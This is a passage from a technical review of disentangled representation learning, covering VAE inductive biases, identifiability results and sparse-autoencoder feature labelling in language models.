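The mechanism also isn't guaranteed to find the true factors because, as Rolínek and colleagues point out, it finds sources of variance rather than statistically independent sources. The VAE recovers the true factors only if they change the images in nearly perpendicular directions and by different amounts. A 2021 paper by the same group tested how much the standard benchmarks depend on that coincidence.

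### Changing the pictures but keeping the factors

Zietlow and colleagues proved that in a simplified linear setting a VAE's axes match those of PCA exactly. A nonlinear VAE differs because it responds to variation around each image. They illustrate this with a cloud of points made up of many small clusters, where the linear VAE aligned its axes with the spread of the whole cloud and the nonlinear one with the spread inside the clusters. A small change to the fine structure of a data set might therefore redirect a VAE's axes even if it barely altered any single image.

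They built such a change for 3D Shapes and for the synthetic shapes.

1. They trained a β-VAE several times on the original pictures, and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. One representation was disentangled and the other entangled.
2. They froze both encoders and continued to give them the original pictures, so the representations stayed the same.
3. They trained another network to take a picture's true factor values and produce a faint pattern to add to it. The training favoured patterns that made the picture easier to rebuild from the entangled representation and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one. Both decoders kept learning at the same time.
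4. They added the patterns to every picture and trained new models on the result.

The pattern could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.175 in 3D Shapes and 0.1 in the synthetic shapes. Every picture still showed the same object with the same factor values. The control used the original pictures with random noise of the same maximum size added. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds.

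| Method | 3D Shapes: original | Designed change | Random noise | Synthetic shapes: original | Designed change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

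SlowVAE is a VAE that also assumes few factors change from one moment to the next. PCL (permutation contrastive learning) learns from the order of observations in a sequence. It is not a VAE and adds no noise of this kind.

On 3D Shapes, the designed change to the images reduced the β-VAE's MIG almost to the plain autoencoder's level, whereas random noise did not lower it. All four kinds of VAE, including those that penalise total correlation, lost more than half of their score. PCL's score barely changed, which suggests that the factors could still be recovered from the altered images.

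The results for the synthetic shapes are weaker. Random noise alone lowered the β-VAE's MIG from 0.23 to 0.14, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the designed change did. Zietlow and colleagues explain that these images differ so little that noise hides factors with small effects, such as orientation.

The size of the drop also depends on which score is used. On 3D Shapes, the designed change lowered the β-VAE's DCI Disentanglement from 0.73 to 0.43, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.56. By that score, over half of the drop could have come from altering the pixels in any way.

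Only a large increase in regularisation strength helped restore the scores on 3D Shapes, and at that strength the models had begun to switch off dimensions they needed.

The experiment shows that the success of these methods on 3D Shapes depends on fine details of the pictures that have nothing to do with which factors produced them. It doesn't show how often real data lack those details, because Zietlow and colleagues used the true factor values and the MIG scores to design a change that defeats this particular mechanism, and natural data aren't designed to make VAEs fail. For the lemon photographs, nobody knows whether browning and camera distance change the pictures in the way that a VAE needs.

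Their appendix compares four entangled β-VAEs trained on the original 3D Shapes pictures. In all four, the two dimensions that carried wall colour and viewing angle mixed these factors in much the same way, with colour as the angle around the centre of the plane and viewing angle as the distance from it. This matters for choosing a run without labels because UDR assumes that entangled models differ from each other. Four runs picked for their low MIG are weak evidence, but they suggest that a shared bias can also lead models to make the same mistakes.

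### Giving the encoder more flexible noise

Many researchers attribute the success of VAEs to the prior, which pushes the latent dimensions to be independent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, by Simon and colleagues, argues that this cannot be the whole explanation. Normalizing flows, networks that convert data into simple random values by reversible steps, are under the same pressure, yet standard flows don't separate the factors. Simon and colleagues think the missing ingredient is restricted noise, which standard flows lack.

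They tested this by training a β-VAE and then a second model with the same architecture, training procedure, prior and penalty, but with a flow producing the encoder's noise. The flow could give the noise almost any shape, including correlations between dimensions. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

| Score | 3D Shapes: restricted noise | Flexible noise | Synthetic shapes: restricted noise | Flexible noise |
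|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI Disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| SAP | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| BetaVAE score | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Every score fell on both data sets. A more flexible encoder can match the prior more closely, so if independence produced the high scores, they should have risen. Some of the drop could be because the flow is harder to train. But Rolínek and colleagues had allowed only tilted ellipses, a much simpler change, and saw the same effect on the synthetic shapes.

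Restricted noise still doesn't guarantee a good result. On 3D Shapes, the ordinary β-VAE's DCI Disentanglement had a standard deviation of 0.30 across seeds, compared with 0.04 for the flexible version. The restriction made good runs possible, but many runs were still poor. The β-VAE's average MIG of 0.23 is also far below the 0.60 that Zietlow and colleagues measured on the same data set with other settings.

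Simon and colleagues conclude that VAEs disentangle because the prior encourages independence across the whole data set while the restricted noise encourages right angles around each image. This would also explain why VAEs do well on synthetic pictures with cleanly separated factors and worse on more complex data. They also prove conditions under which right angles make the factors identifiable.

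### When the same pressure misleads

The preference for right angles operates whether or not the true factors have that property. Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin (2019), in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe it as a known bias of the approximation that VAEs use. With β = 1, the VAE's loss is equal to

$$-\log p(x)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

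Here *p(z|x)* is the true distribution of the latent values given the image, according to the decoder, and *q(z|x)* is the encoder's approximation to it. Because the encoder's noise is independent across dimensions, the second term can reach zero only if the dimensions are also independent under *p(z|x)*. A decoder that makes the approximation accurate can therefore have a lower loss than one that describes the data better.

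Suppose two components have overlapping effects, such as brightening the same pixels. A bright picture shows that their sum is high, but not how much each contributes, so a higher estimate for one means a lower estimate for the other. The encoder can't express that link. Components whose effects on the picture are at right angles avoid the problem. So does a component that the decoder ignores, because its true distribution given the picture is the prior.

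Stühmer and colleagues calculated the effect in factor analysis, where the data are weighted sums of normally distributed factors plus noise. In their example, the log-likelihood was −17.82 whether the components were at right angles or rotated by 45 degrees. The lower bound that a VAE maximises was also −17.82 with right angles, but fell to −57.16 after the rotation. They consider the bias harmless in this linear case, and perhaps helpful, because it selects one sensible solution from many equally good ones.

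The next experiment used points in a plane, generated from three independent components with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were common. The fit started from the true components, which favored keeping them. With β = 1, the fitted directions moved closer to right angles than the true ones. With β = 5, one component disappeared and the other two became exactly perpendicular.

The result would count as disentangled, but it describes the data wrongly. A larger β makes this worse by pulling the encoder's output closer to the prior. Stühmer and colleagues say β-VAE is "enhancing a statistical bug" and warn that it can prevent people from discovering the underlying model.

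The example is deliberately small, since a plane has only two perpendicular directions and the space of photographs with thousands of pixels has many. But the same loss of components occurs with pictures. Rolínek and colleagues found that too large a β left fewer active dimensions than there were factors, and Higgins and colleagues had already noticed that factors affecting only a few pixels could be lost.

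Real factors may also overlap even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. Suppose two heart conditions both widen the same part of a heartbeat's trace, and each also changes something else. If their effects are equally large and meet at an angle of 60 degrees, the noise penalty is about 13% lower when one dimension holds the shared widening and the other holds the difference between the conditions. A VAE would favour that arrangement on every run. Both traversals could look clean and the runs would agree, but neither dimension would correspond to a condition that a patient can have.

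Stühmer and colleagues propose a prior that is not rotationally symmetric, so its shape helps to select the axes. In the synthetic shapes, for example, the horizontal and vertical positions fill a square. A prior with heavy tails fits the square's diagonals better, while one with light tails fits its sides. They chose light tails for this data set because they wanted the axes to follow the sides. For a set of synthetic faces, slightly heavy tails worked better.

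With β = 1, the new prior gave a higher average MIG than the standard one on the synthetic shapes, over 50 runs of each. The model could also learn the shape of the prior's tails during training, which worked well on the faces and on Cars3D. But the learned shape is only the one that best fits the data under the model's other assumptions. Someone who already knows that position has a horizontal and a vertical part can check whether the model found them.

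## Which extra assumptions or labels make the factors recoverable?

A VAE's noise favours some axes over others, but nobody chose that preference to match the real factors. Researchers have looked for conditions that make the factors provably identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine them up to harmless changes such as order and scale. Some conditions require extra information about the inputs, and others restrict how the factors can change the data.

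### A side variable for every input

Suppose *a* and *b*, the two bell-curve factors from the 20-degree example, describe photographs from two days. On the first day both factors have a variance of 1, so the rotated dimensions *z₁* and *z₂* are also independent. On the second day the variance of *a* rises to 4 while the variance of *b* stays at 1, and the rotated dimensions have a correlation of −0.43. Someone who knows the date of each photograph can reject the rotation by requiring the dimensions to be independent on each day.

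The date is a side variable, an observed quantity that changes how the factors are distributed. A time or a class label can also be a side variable. A side variable helps only if it affects the factors differently. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated pair would still have been independent on both days.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* proved that a side variable can identify the factors even when the mixing is nonlinear. The factors must be independent once the side variable is known, and the side variable must change their distributions in enough different ways. For *n* factors, the proof requires 2*n* + 1 values of the side variable. The lemon photographs have only three labels, which would be enough for one factor.

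Khemakhem and colleagues built this idea into a VAE in 2020, as *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes. Their identifiable VAE replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on the side variable *u*:

$$\text{loss}(x,u)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,u)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x,u)\,\|\,p(z|u)\big),\qquad p(z|u)=\prod_i p(z_i|u)$$

Each *p(z_i|u)* belongs to the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the bell curve, and the network learns how each distribution's parameters depend on *u*. The decoder must be injective, meaning that two different lists of latent values never produce the same picture.

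This guarantee requires recording *u* for every input and trusting that the factors are independent given *u*. If the lemon photographer moved closer to the worst of the bad lemons, distance and browning would still be dependent within the "bad" label, and the guarantee would not apply. The proof also assumes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) treats identifiability as resolved by side variables and studies how many observations are needed.

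### Pairs of inputs that share some factors

In the example of the four faces, code A used one bit for gender and one for age, while code B mixed them. Suppose the photographs come in pairs that differ in either gender or age but not both, and nobody records which. Code A changes one bit for every pair. Code B changes one bit between a young woman and a young man but two between a young woman and an old woman, so requiring a one-bit change for every pair rules it out. Of the 24 possible codes, only the eight disentangled ones meet this requirement.

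*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, a 2020 paper by Locatello and five colleagues, proves a general version of this. Knowing how many factors changed within each pair, but not which ones, is enough to learn a disentangled representation. The paper's practical algorithms do not even need the number:

1. Encode both pictures.
2. For each dimension, measure how far apart the two encodings are.
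3. Treat dimensions whose difference is less than halfway between the smallest and the largest as shared, and give both pictures the average encoding there.
4. Decode both pictures, so that the remaining dimensions have to account for whatever differs.

Pairs can also remove the reference ambiguity, in which a model measures viewing angle from the front of one car and the side of another. If a pair shows two cars from the same angle, such a model gives the two images different values on its angle dimension as well as its car dimension, although only the car differs.

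Somebody has to obtain suitable pairs, for example from neighbouring video frames or by photographing each lemon from two distances. The factors also have to change separately in at least some pairs. If a camera's flash fires only in close-ups, no pair can separate brightness from distance. A system that can act on its surroundings can collect its own pairs by observing a scene before and after each action. Dang-Nhu et al. (2026) prove in *Disentangled Representation Learning Through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* that such interaction can reveal how the available actions divide into separate groups, and they test their method in three environments.

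### A small number of labels

Pairs leave eight possible codes for the faces because they don't determine which bit stands for gender or whether 1 means old. Labels alone can determine both, and they also supply the names of the factors. Labelling one photograph of a young woman as 0 0 leaves six of the 24 codes. Labelling a photograph of a second kind of face leaves two, and labelling a third kind leaves one.

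Few labels may be enough in practice. Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), reports that labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were sufficient on seven data sets, even when the labels were imprecise. For the synthetic shapes, that would be about 74 to 3,700 images. A researcher can use the labels to choose among models trained without them, or to penalize the encoder during training when its output differs from the label.

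That penalty corrects the encoder directly and the decoder only indirectly. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, added a term for the decoder. For each labelled image, the decoder receives the true factor values in place of the encoder's estimates and has to reproduce the image from them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsupervised}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y|x)\big]+\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x|y)\big]$$

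Here *y* is the list of labelled factors, and the weights α and τ control the encoder's and the decoder's penalties. The extra term matters for naming because a dimension can mean one thing in the encoder and another in the decoder, as in the lemon example. Nie and colleagues labelled between 1% and 2.5% of the images in three synthetic data sets. In most comparisons, their version had a higher MIG than the encoder-only versions, and its estimates were closer to the true labels.

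Someone still has to know which factors matter and be able to measure them. The model of Nie and colleagues puts the labelled factors in one part of the representation and everything else in another, and the labels justify names only for the first part. Funke and colleagues showed that if the labelled factors are correlated, even a label on every image may not be enough to recover them when training also forces the dimensions to be independent.

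### Limits on how factors change the data

Researchers with no labels, pairs or side variables can restrict the decoder. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) compares several restrictions for independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. The results showing that the factors can be recovered also need some technical conditions.

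| Decoders allowed | What they preserve | Are the factors identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps | Straight lines and proportions | Yes |
| Local isometries | Small distances | Yes |
| Conformal maps | Angles, although the scale can vary from place to place | Yes |
| Orthogonal maps | Right angles between the factors' effects | Locally; the full question was open in 2022 |
| Volume-preserving maps | Volumes | No, not even locally |

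"Locally" means that no continuous series of equally good solutions leads away from the true one, though a separate solution might exist elsewhere. The restrictions work by excluding the twin decoders that the 2019 theorem constructs. Those twins stretch and squeeze the latent space by different amounts in different directions, which a volume-preserving map can do but a conformal map can't. In the earlier example with an object's position and size, the theorem's function mixed the factors but preserved areas, because its Jacobian had determinant 1.

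All the positive results in the table need independent factors. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Independence* that, without an assumption about how the factors are distributed, even local isometries determine them only up to an affine transformation (a linear mixture plus a shift). They instead make assumptions about which parts of the data each factor changes. In the simplest case, each factor changes its own set of pixels, as when an image contains several objects that don't overlap. A dimension that mixed two objects would change both sets of pixels and break the rule. Matthes and colleagues proved that a model that obeys such a rule and reproduces the data recovers the factors, even if they are dependent. If each factor is a whole object with several properties, the result guarantees only that the model separates the objects from one another, and position and colour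 may still be mixed within each object.

Matthes and colleagues acknowledge that shadows, reflections and objects that partly hide each other break the simplest rule, which doesn't let different factors affect the same pixels. Their looser rules allow some overlap. One lets two factors affect some of the same pixels as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. Another requires the true axes to give the Jacobian with the most zeros. In their experiments with two, three and five groups of factors, a penalty on overlap recovered the groups reliably when the true overlap was small. As the overlap grew, training became more likely to settle on a poor solution.

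None of these rules would separate browning from camera distance in the lemon example. Browning changes the pixels in the brown patches, and camera distance changes those pixels and many others. Adding some browning to the distance dimension would therefore add no nonzero entries to the Jacobian, so counting zeros wouldn't detect the mixture either.

Factors may be easier to recover from measurements other than pixels. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) assumes that some measurements, called anchor features, each depend on only one factor. If a measurement depends only on *a*, it depends on both *z₁* and *z₂* after a 20-degree rotation, so it is no longer an anchor in the rotated model. The paper proves that the correlations among the measurements determine which ones are anchors and how many factors there are. A pixel in a photograph is rarely an anchor, since lighting,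 distance and the object can all affect it.

Proofs of this kind depend on all their conditions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives an example that meets all but one of its theorem's conditions, with four hidden yes/no factors and 12 observed yes/no items. Reshuffling the 16 combinations of the hidden factors gives a second model that produces the same observations with the same probabilities but differs from the first by more than the order of its factors.

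### Right angles and every combination

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, ICML 2026) allows dependent factors and uses no labels. Its two main assumptions concern the function **f** that turns factors into data and the values the factors can take.

The first is that the factors act at right angles. At every point,

$$c_i\cdot c_j=0\quad\text{whenever } i\neq j$$

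Here *c_i* is column *i* of the Jacobian of **f**. A small change in one factor therefore changes the data in a direction perpendicular to the effect of any other factor. The second part of the assumption rules out purely joint variation. If the axes of two models of the same data appear to stay at a fixed angle to each other when factors vary one at a time, the angle must also stay fixed when several factors vary together.

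The second assumption is that every combination of factor values is possible. The set of possible values must fill a box after each factor is stretched or squeezed separately. The factors can still be correlated, so some combinations may be rare.

The paper proves two propositions. Both assume that **f** has an inverse and is real-analytic, which means that its behaviour around any one point determines it everywhere.

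- **Proposition 1:** if the first assumption holds, the factors are independent and at most one follows a bell curve, then they are identifiable up to order and a separate rescaling of each. **f** must also behave regularly at the extremes of each factor.
- **Proposition 2:** if both assumptions hold and the factors have bounded ranges, they are identifiable in the same sense even when they are dependent.

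Simon and colleagues explain the second assumption with a ball on a field. Its position can be described by Cartesian coordinates, along and across the field, or by polar coordinates, its distance and direction from the centre. Both satisfy the right-angle condition, because moving the ball outwards is perpendicular to moving it around the centre. If the coordinates may be dependent, the right-angle condition alone is not enough to choose between them.

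On a football pitch of 105 by 68 metres, any position along the pitch can go with any position across it. In polar coordinates, the possible distances from the centre depend on the direction. The ball can be 60 metres away near a corner, but only 34 metres away straight towards a touchline. The second assumption therefore selects Cartesian coordinates over polar ones. It also rules out Cartesian axes turned by 20 degrees, because the range of one coordinate would then depend on the value of the other.

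The choice depends on the shape of the field. Suppose javelins land between 50 and 90 metres away inside a narrow wedge. Every distance in that range can occur with every direction in the wedge, but a javelin can't land 90 metres forward and 15 metres to the side, because that spot is about 91 metres away, beyond the 90-metre limit. For these data the same assumption selects distance and direction. Simon and colleagues' result can therefore give different descriptions of position for different sets of landing spots.

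### How the proof works

The proof shows that if two models both satisfy the assumptions and fit the data perfectly, their dimensions can differ only in order and scale.

1. Let **h** be the function that converts one model's latent values into the other's. Because both models have perpendicular effects, the Jacobian of **h** is a rotation or reflection *R* with a separate rescaling of each dimension before and after it. *R* could differ from point to point.
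2. Stretch both sets of latent values to fill a box. **h** then maps the box to itself and takes faces to faces.
3. Moving within a face keeps the image within a face. This forces one row and one column of *R* to have a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1.
4. Along an edge, enough faces meet to fix the whole of *R*, which can only reorder the dimensions and reverse some of them. Since *R* varies continuously, it cannot jump from one ordering to another, so it is constant along the edge.
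5. At a corner, an edge leads off in every direction, so *R* does not change when any one dimension varies alone. The ban on purely joint variation then means that it does not change when they vary together either.
6. Because the functions are analytic, *R* is constant throughout the box. **h** therefore only reorders and rescales the dimensions.

Step 5 depends heavily on the assumption. In two dimensions, for example, an angle proportional to *u₁*(1 − *u₁*)*u₂*(1 − *u₂*) is zero along all four edges of the square and positive everywhere inside, and steps 1 to 4 would not rule out a rotation by this angle. This does not show that two orthogonal models could differ in this way, but the assumption excludes the possibility. Simon and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that a purely joint effect would belong to several factors together and to none of them individually. That is a reasonable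 view of what a factor should be, but it restricts the models further than requiring right angles does.

### The 720 trained models

Simon and colleagues tested the propositions with normalizing flows. They generated data from three, six or nine factors, which were independent in half the experiments and strongly dependent in the other half. In the dependent half, they drew part of the data from a uniform distribution so that every combination of factor values could occur. The generating function was either conformal or a more general function with perpendicular effects. In each of the 12 conditions, they trained 30 models with a right-angle penalty and 30 without it, for a total of 720 models.

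The penalty compares the product of the lengths of the Jacobian's columns with the volume they enclose:

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lVert c_i\rVert-\log\lvert\det J\rvert$$

The penalty is zero only when the columns are perpendicular. For example, two columns of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have a penalty of about 0.14.

All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well on dependent factors as on independent ones. The paper gives exact averages for six independent factors. The mean correlation coefficient in the table is the average rank correlation between each learned dimension and the factor matched to it, so 1 means that every dimension rises or falls steadily with its own factor.

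| Model | Mean correlation coefficient | MIG | DCI Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

This is strong evidence that the penalty does what the theory predicts when the assumptions hold. It isn't evidence that the assumptions hold for photographs or heartbeats, because Simon and colleagues generated the data to satisfy them. Each observation was a short list of numbers, and the method calculates the full Jacobian at every training step, which they say would take too much computation for images. In their experiments with pictures, they only removed the restriction on a VAE's noise and observed that its scores fell.

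Recovery was also worse with nine factors. Some training runs ended with the latent space folded over itself. These folded solutions fitted the data fairly well but broke the second assumption. Simon and colleagues added a penalty for points near the boundary that landed outside the expected region. They acknowledge that this requires mild prior knowledge of the data's domain.

### Does this overturn the impossibility theorem?

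Simon and colleagues' Proposition 1 is compatible with the 2019 impossibility theorem, although they write that it "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". The 2019 theorem concerns arbitrary ways of generating data, while the new propositions concern a restricted class.

In the example with position and size, suppose the two factors change the picture by equal amounts and at right angles. At the point worked through earlier, the two dimensions of the theorem's twin model would change the picture at about 63 degrees to each other. Both models fit the data perfectly, but the right-angle condition rules out the twin. Locatello and colleagues had said that an inductive bias could favour the true factors in this way. Simon and colleagues advanced on this by stating one such bias precisely and proving what follows from it. Their method also needs no labels. However, it doesn't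 recover factors that break its assumptions, and the theorem still applies to anyone who has no reason to believe those assumptions.

The paper partly avoids this difficulty by defining a meaningful factor as one that meets the right-angle condition. By this definition, two properties that change the data in overlapping directions aren't separate factors, so failing to find them isn't an error. But a cardiologist would probably consider two heart conditions separate even if both widen the same part of a heartbeat's trace.

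### Can anyone check the conditions?

According to Simon and colleagues, the right-angle condition is not an empirical property to verify in a particular data set. Measuring the angles between the true factors' effects requires knowing the factors, and anyone who knows them has little need for the method. Without that knowledge, a researcher can only check the angles in the learned model, which training has already pushed towards 90 degrees.

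A poor fit would sometimes show that the condition is false. With two factors this test is weak, because any small patch of a smooth surface can be covered with a grid whose lines cross at right angles. A model with perpendicular effects can therefore fit the patch whatever the true factors are.

The condition is doubtful for the lemons. Moving the camera closer and browning both enlarge the brown patches in the picture, so on balance the two factors darken the same pixels around the patches' edges, and their effects are not at right angles.

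The angles also depend on the units of measurement. Rolínek and colleagues used an example decoder with outputs 4*x* + *y*, −3*x* + *y* and 5*x* − *y*, in which the effects of *x* and *y* meet at about 109 degrees. Recording the third output in units 2.24 times as large would make the effects perpendicular without changing *x* or *y*. Pixels share a natural scale, but blood pressure, age and heart rate do not, so in a data set that combines them, the choice of units would affect what counts as a factor.

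Ordinary scenes can also break the requirement that the function be analytic and invertible. An object hidden behind another can move without changing the picture, so the picture doesn't determine its position. An analytic function that stays constant over a stretch of one factor's range must stay constant over the whole range, but the picture changes once the object comes into view.

The second assumption describes the range of possible data, and a finite sample gives little evidence about that range. Ten factors that are each either high or low have 1,024 combinations, so the 2,533 lemon photographs would supply about two and a half examples of each if they were spread evenly. The proof relies on the extreme corners of the range. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data may lack some combinations, such as certain pairings of temperature and altitude.

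Learning nearly the same representation in every training run doesn't show that it matches the factors that generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson et al., 2026) calls consistency across runs statistical identifiability and a match with the generating factors structural identifiability. Structural identifiability requires additional assumptions about how the data arose. Under such assumptions, the paper recommends applying ICA to a trained network's representation. With this step, a plain autoencoder reached state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks. In a large model of cell microscopy images, ICA separated biological variation from technical differences between batches, and the model generalised substantially better. A user can measure that improvement without knowing every factor, though it supports the separation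 as a whole more than the name of any one dimension.

### Recovered factors still have no names

Even when all the assumptions hold, an identifiable model returns its factors in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. If one factor is camera distance, its values might rise or fall as the camera moves away. Simon and colleagues also allow each factor to be stretched unevenly, as long as its values stay in order. The dimension could then follow the distance in metres, its logarithm or its percentile, so a step from 1 to 2 need not mean the same change in distance as a step from 2 to 3.

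These ambiguities don't prevent the factors from being separated, but someone still has to name the factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, often don't closely match meaningful concepts when they rely on inductive biases to separate the factors. Its method explicitly links each part of the representation to a factor.

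The recovered factors may also differ from the ones people have words for. A coach might think about how far forward and how far sideways each javelin lands, while the recovered factors would be distance and direction, in no particular order. The coach would have to measure some throws to find out that one of them was distance.

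## Do the names given to features inside language models fare better?

Researchers who study language models assume instead that a very large number of factors matter across all texts, but only a few at any one point in a text. They look for these factors inside the network. For each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, and researchers want to know what those numbers stand for.

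Individual positions in the list are hard to name because most respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has positions by giving each feature its own direction, which combines many positions. The directions can't all be at right angles, but their overlap causes little interference if few features are active at once.

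### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions without labels. Like a VAE, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its middle layer is much wider than the input, and only a few of the middle values may differ from zero:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}},\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

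Here *x* is the list of activations and *f* is the list of feature values. The function σ turns negative values into zero, and λ sets the penalty on active features. Column *i* of the decoder matrix is the direction of feature *i*. Some versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values for each token.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. The SAEs expanded the model's 2,304 activations at one layer into 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Typical SAEs have 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026).

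### What sparsity contributes

Sparsity can select axes in the way that restricted noise does in a VAE. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and usually appear separately. An SAE with the right directions needs one active feature to rebuild either of them. If both its directions are rotated by 20 degrees, it needs both to rebuild one of the features, with values that add up to 1.28 instead of 1. It can't rebuild the other exactly, because that would require a negative value, which the SAE doesn't allow. Rotating sparse features therefore makes the code less sparse, so a sparsity penalty can favor the original directions in a way that a bell-curve prior, which rotation leaves unchanged, can't.

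Sparsity also seems to make the parts of a network easier to label. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that few of its neurons are active at once. A second model labelled 100 of the first model's neurons and used the labels to predict where they would be active, with an accuracy of 0.866. The accuracy was 0.667 for an ordinary network of the same width, and guessing gives 0.5.

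Proofs that sparse features can be recovered depend on conditions. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a condition on the spark of a set of directions, the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2*k*, each activation has at most one code with *k* or fewer active features. Two such codes for the same activation would differ in at most 2*k* features, so 2*k* or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition. For example, three directions in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3, so a code with one active feature is unique, but a code with two may not be.

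That argument assumes the directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the directions are also identifiable if each input contains few features, the directions are nearly perpendicular and there is enough data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the features in the extreme case where almost every input has a single active feature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it is poorly understood whether real SAEs meet such conditions. It also argues that the usual encoder is too simple to find the best sparse code even when the directions are known.

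Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each input. They gave the SAEs the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features across a batch rather than the number for each input, recovered three of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common features. Every design still accounted for 71% of the variance.

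Random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 101, far above 2 × 20, so the sparse codes were unique. Most of the SAEs still didn't find the directions. An identifiability proof shows that the data determine the answer, but training may still not reach it.

### How the features get their names

There are so many features that researchers usually have another language model name them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure.

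1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the network and the SAE, and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the tokens responsible.
3. Ask a language model to describe in a sentence what the passages have in common.
4. Give the description to a scoring model along with new passages, and ask which of them activate the feature. This test is called detection.

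Two other tests work on single tokens. In fuzzing, the scoring model judges whether the right tokens are marked. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200.

A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model is shown. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were specific but missed much of what activated the feature. When they sampled passages evenly from weak to strong activation, some labels became too broad to be useful.

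This procedure has two advantages over naming from traversals. It uses real text, and it tests each label on passages that the labelling model has not seen. But it describes only what activates a feature, which is the encoder's side. A traversal shows the decoder's side, and its counterpart in a language model is steering. As *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) explains, steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

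$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,d_f$$

In language models too, a feature's effect on the output can differ from what its activating text suggests. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of the text that activated it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the passages that most activated one feature supported the label "AI self-disclaimer", but stronger steering with it produced a different kind of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that researchers need to compare a feature's effects across contexts before treating them as one effect.

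### Wrong labels and unstable scores

A plausible label for a feature can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit this label did not activate the feature, because it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Testing a feature on new texts written from its label can show that the label is too broad.

Detection is poor at catching labels that are too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", the label "the name Tom" covers every passage that activates it, and randomly chosen passages will rarely include a "Tom" that doesn't activate it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that broad labels can therefore score well even when they are inaccurate. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned the labels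 of some features into search patterns. About half the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

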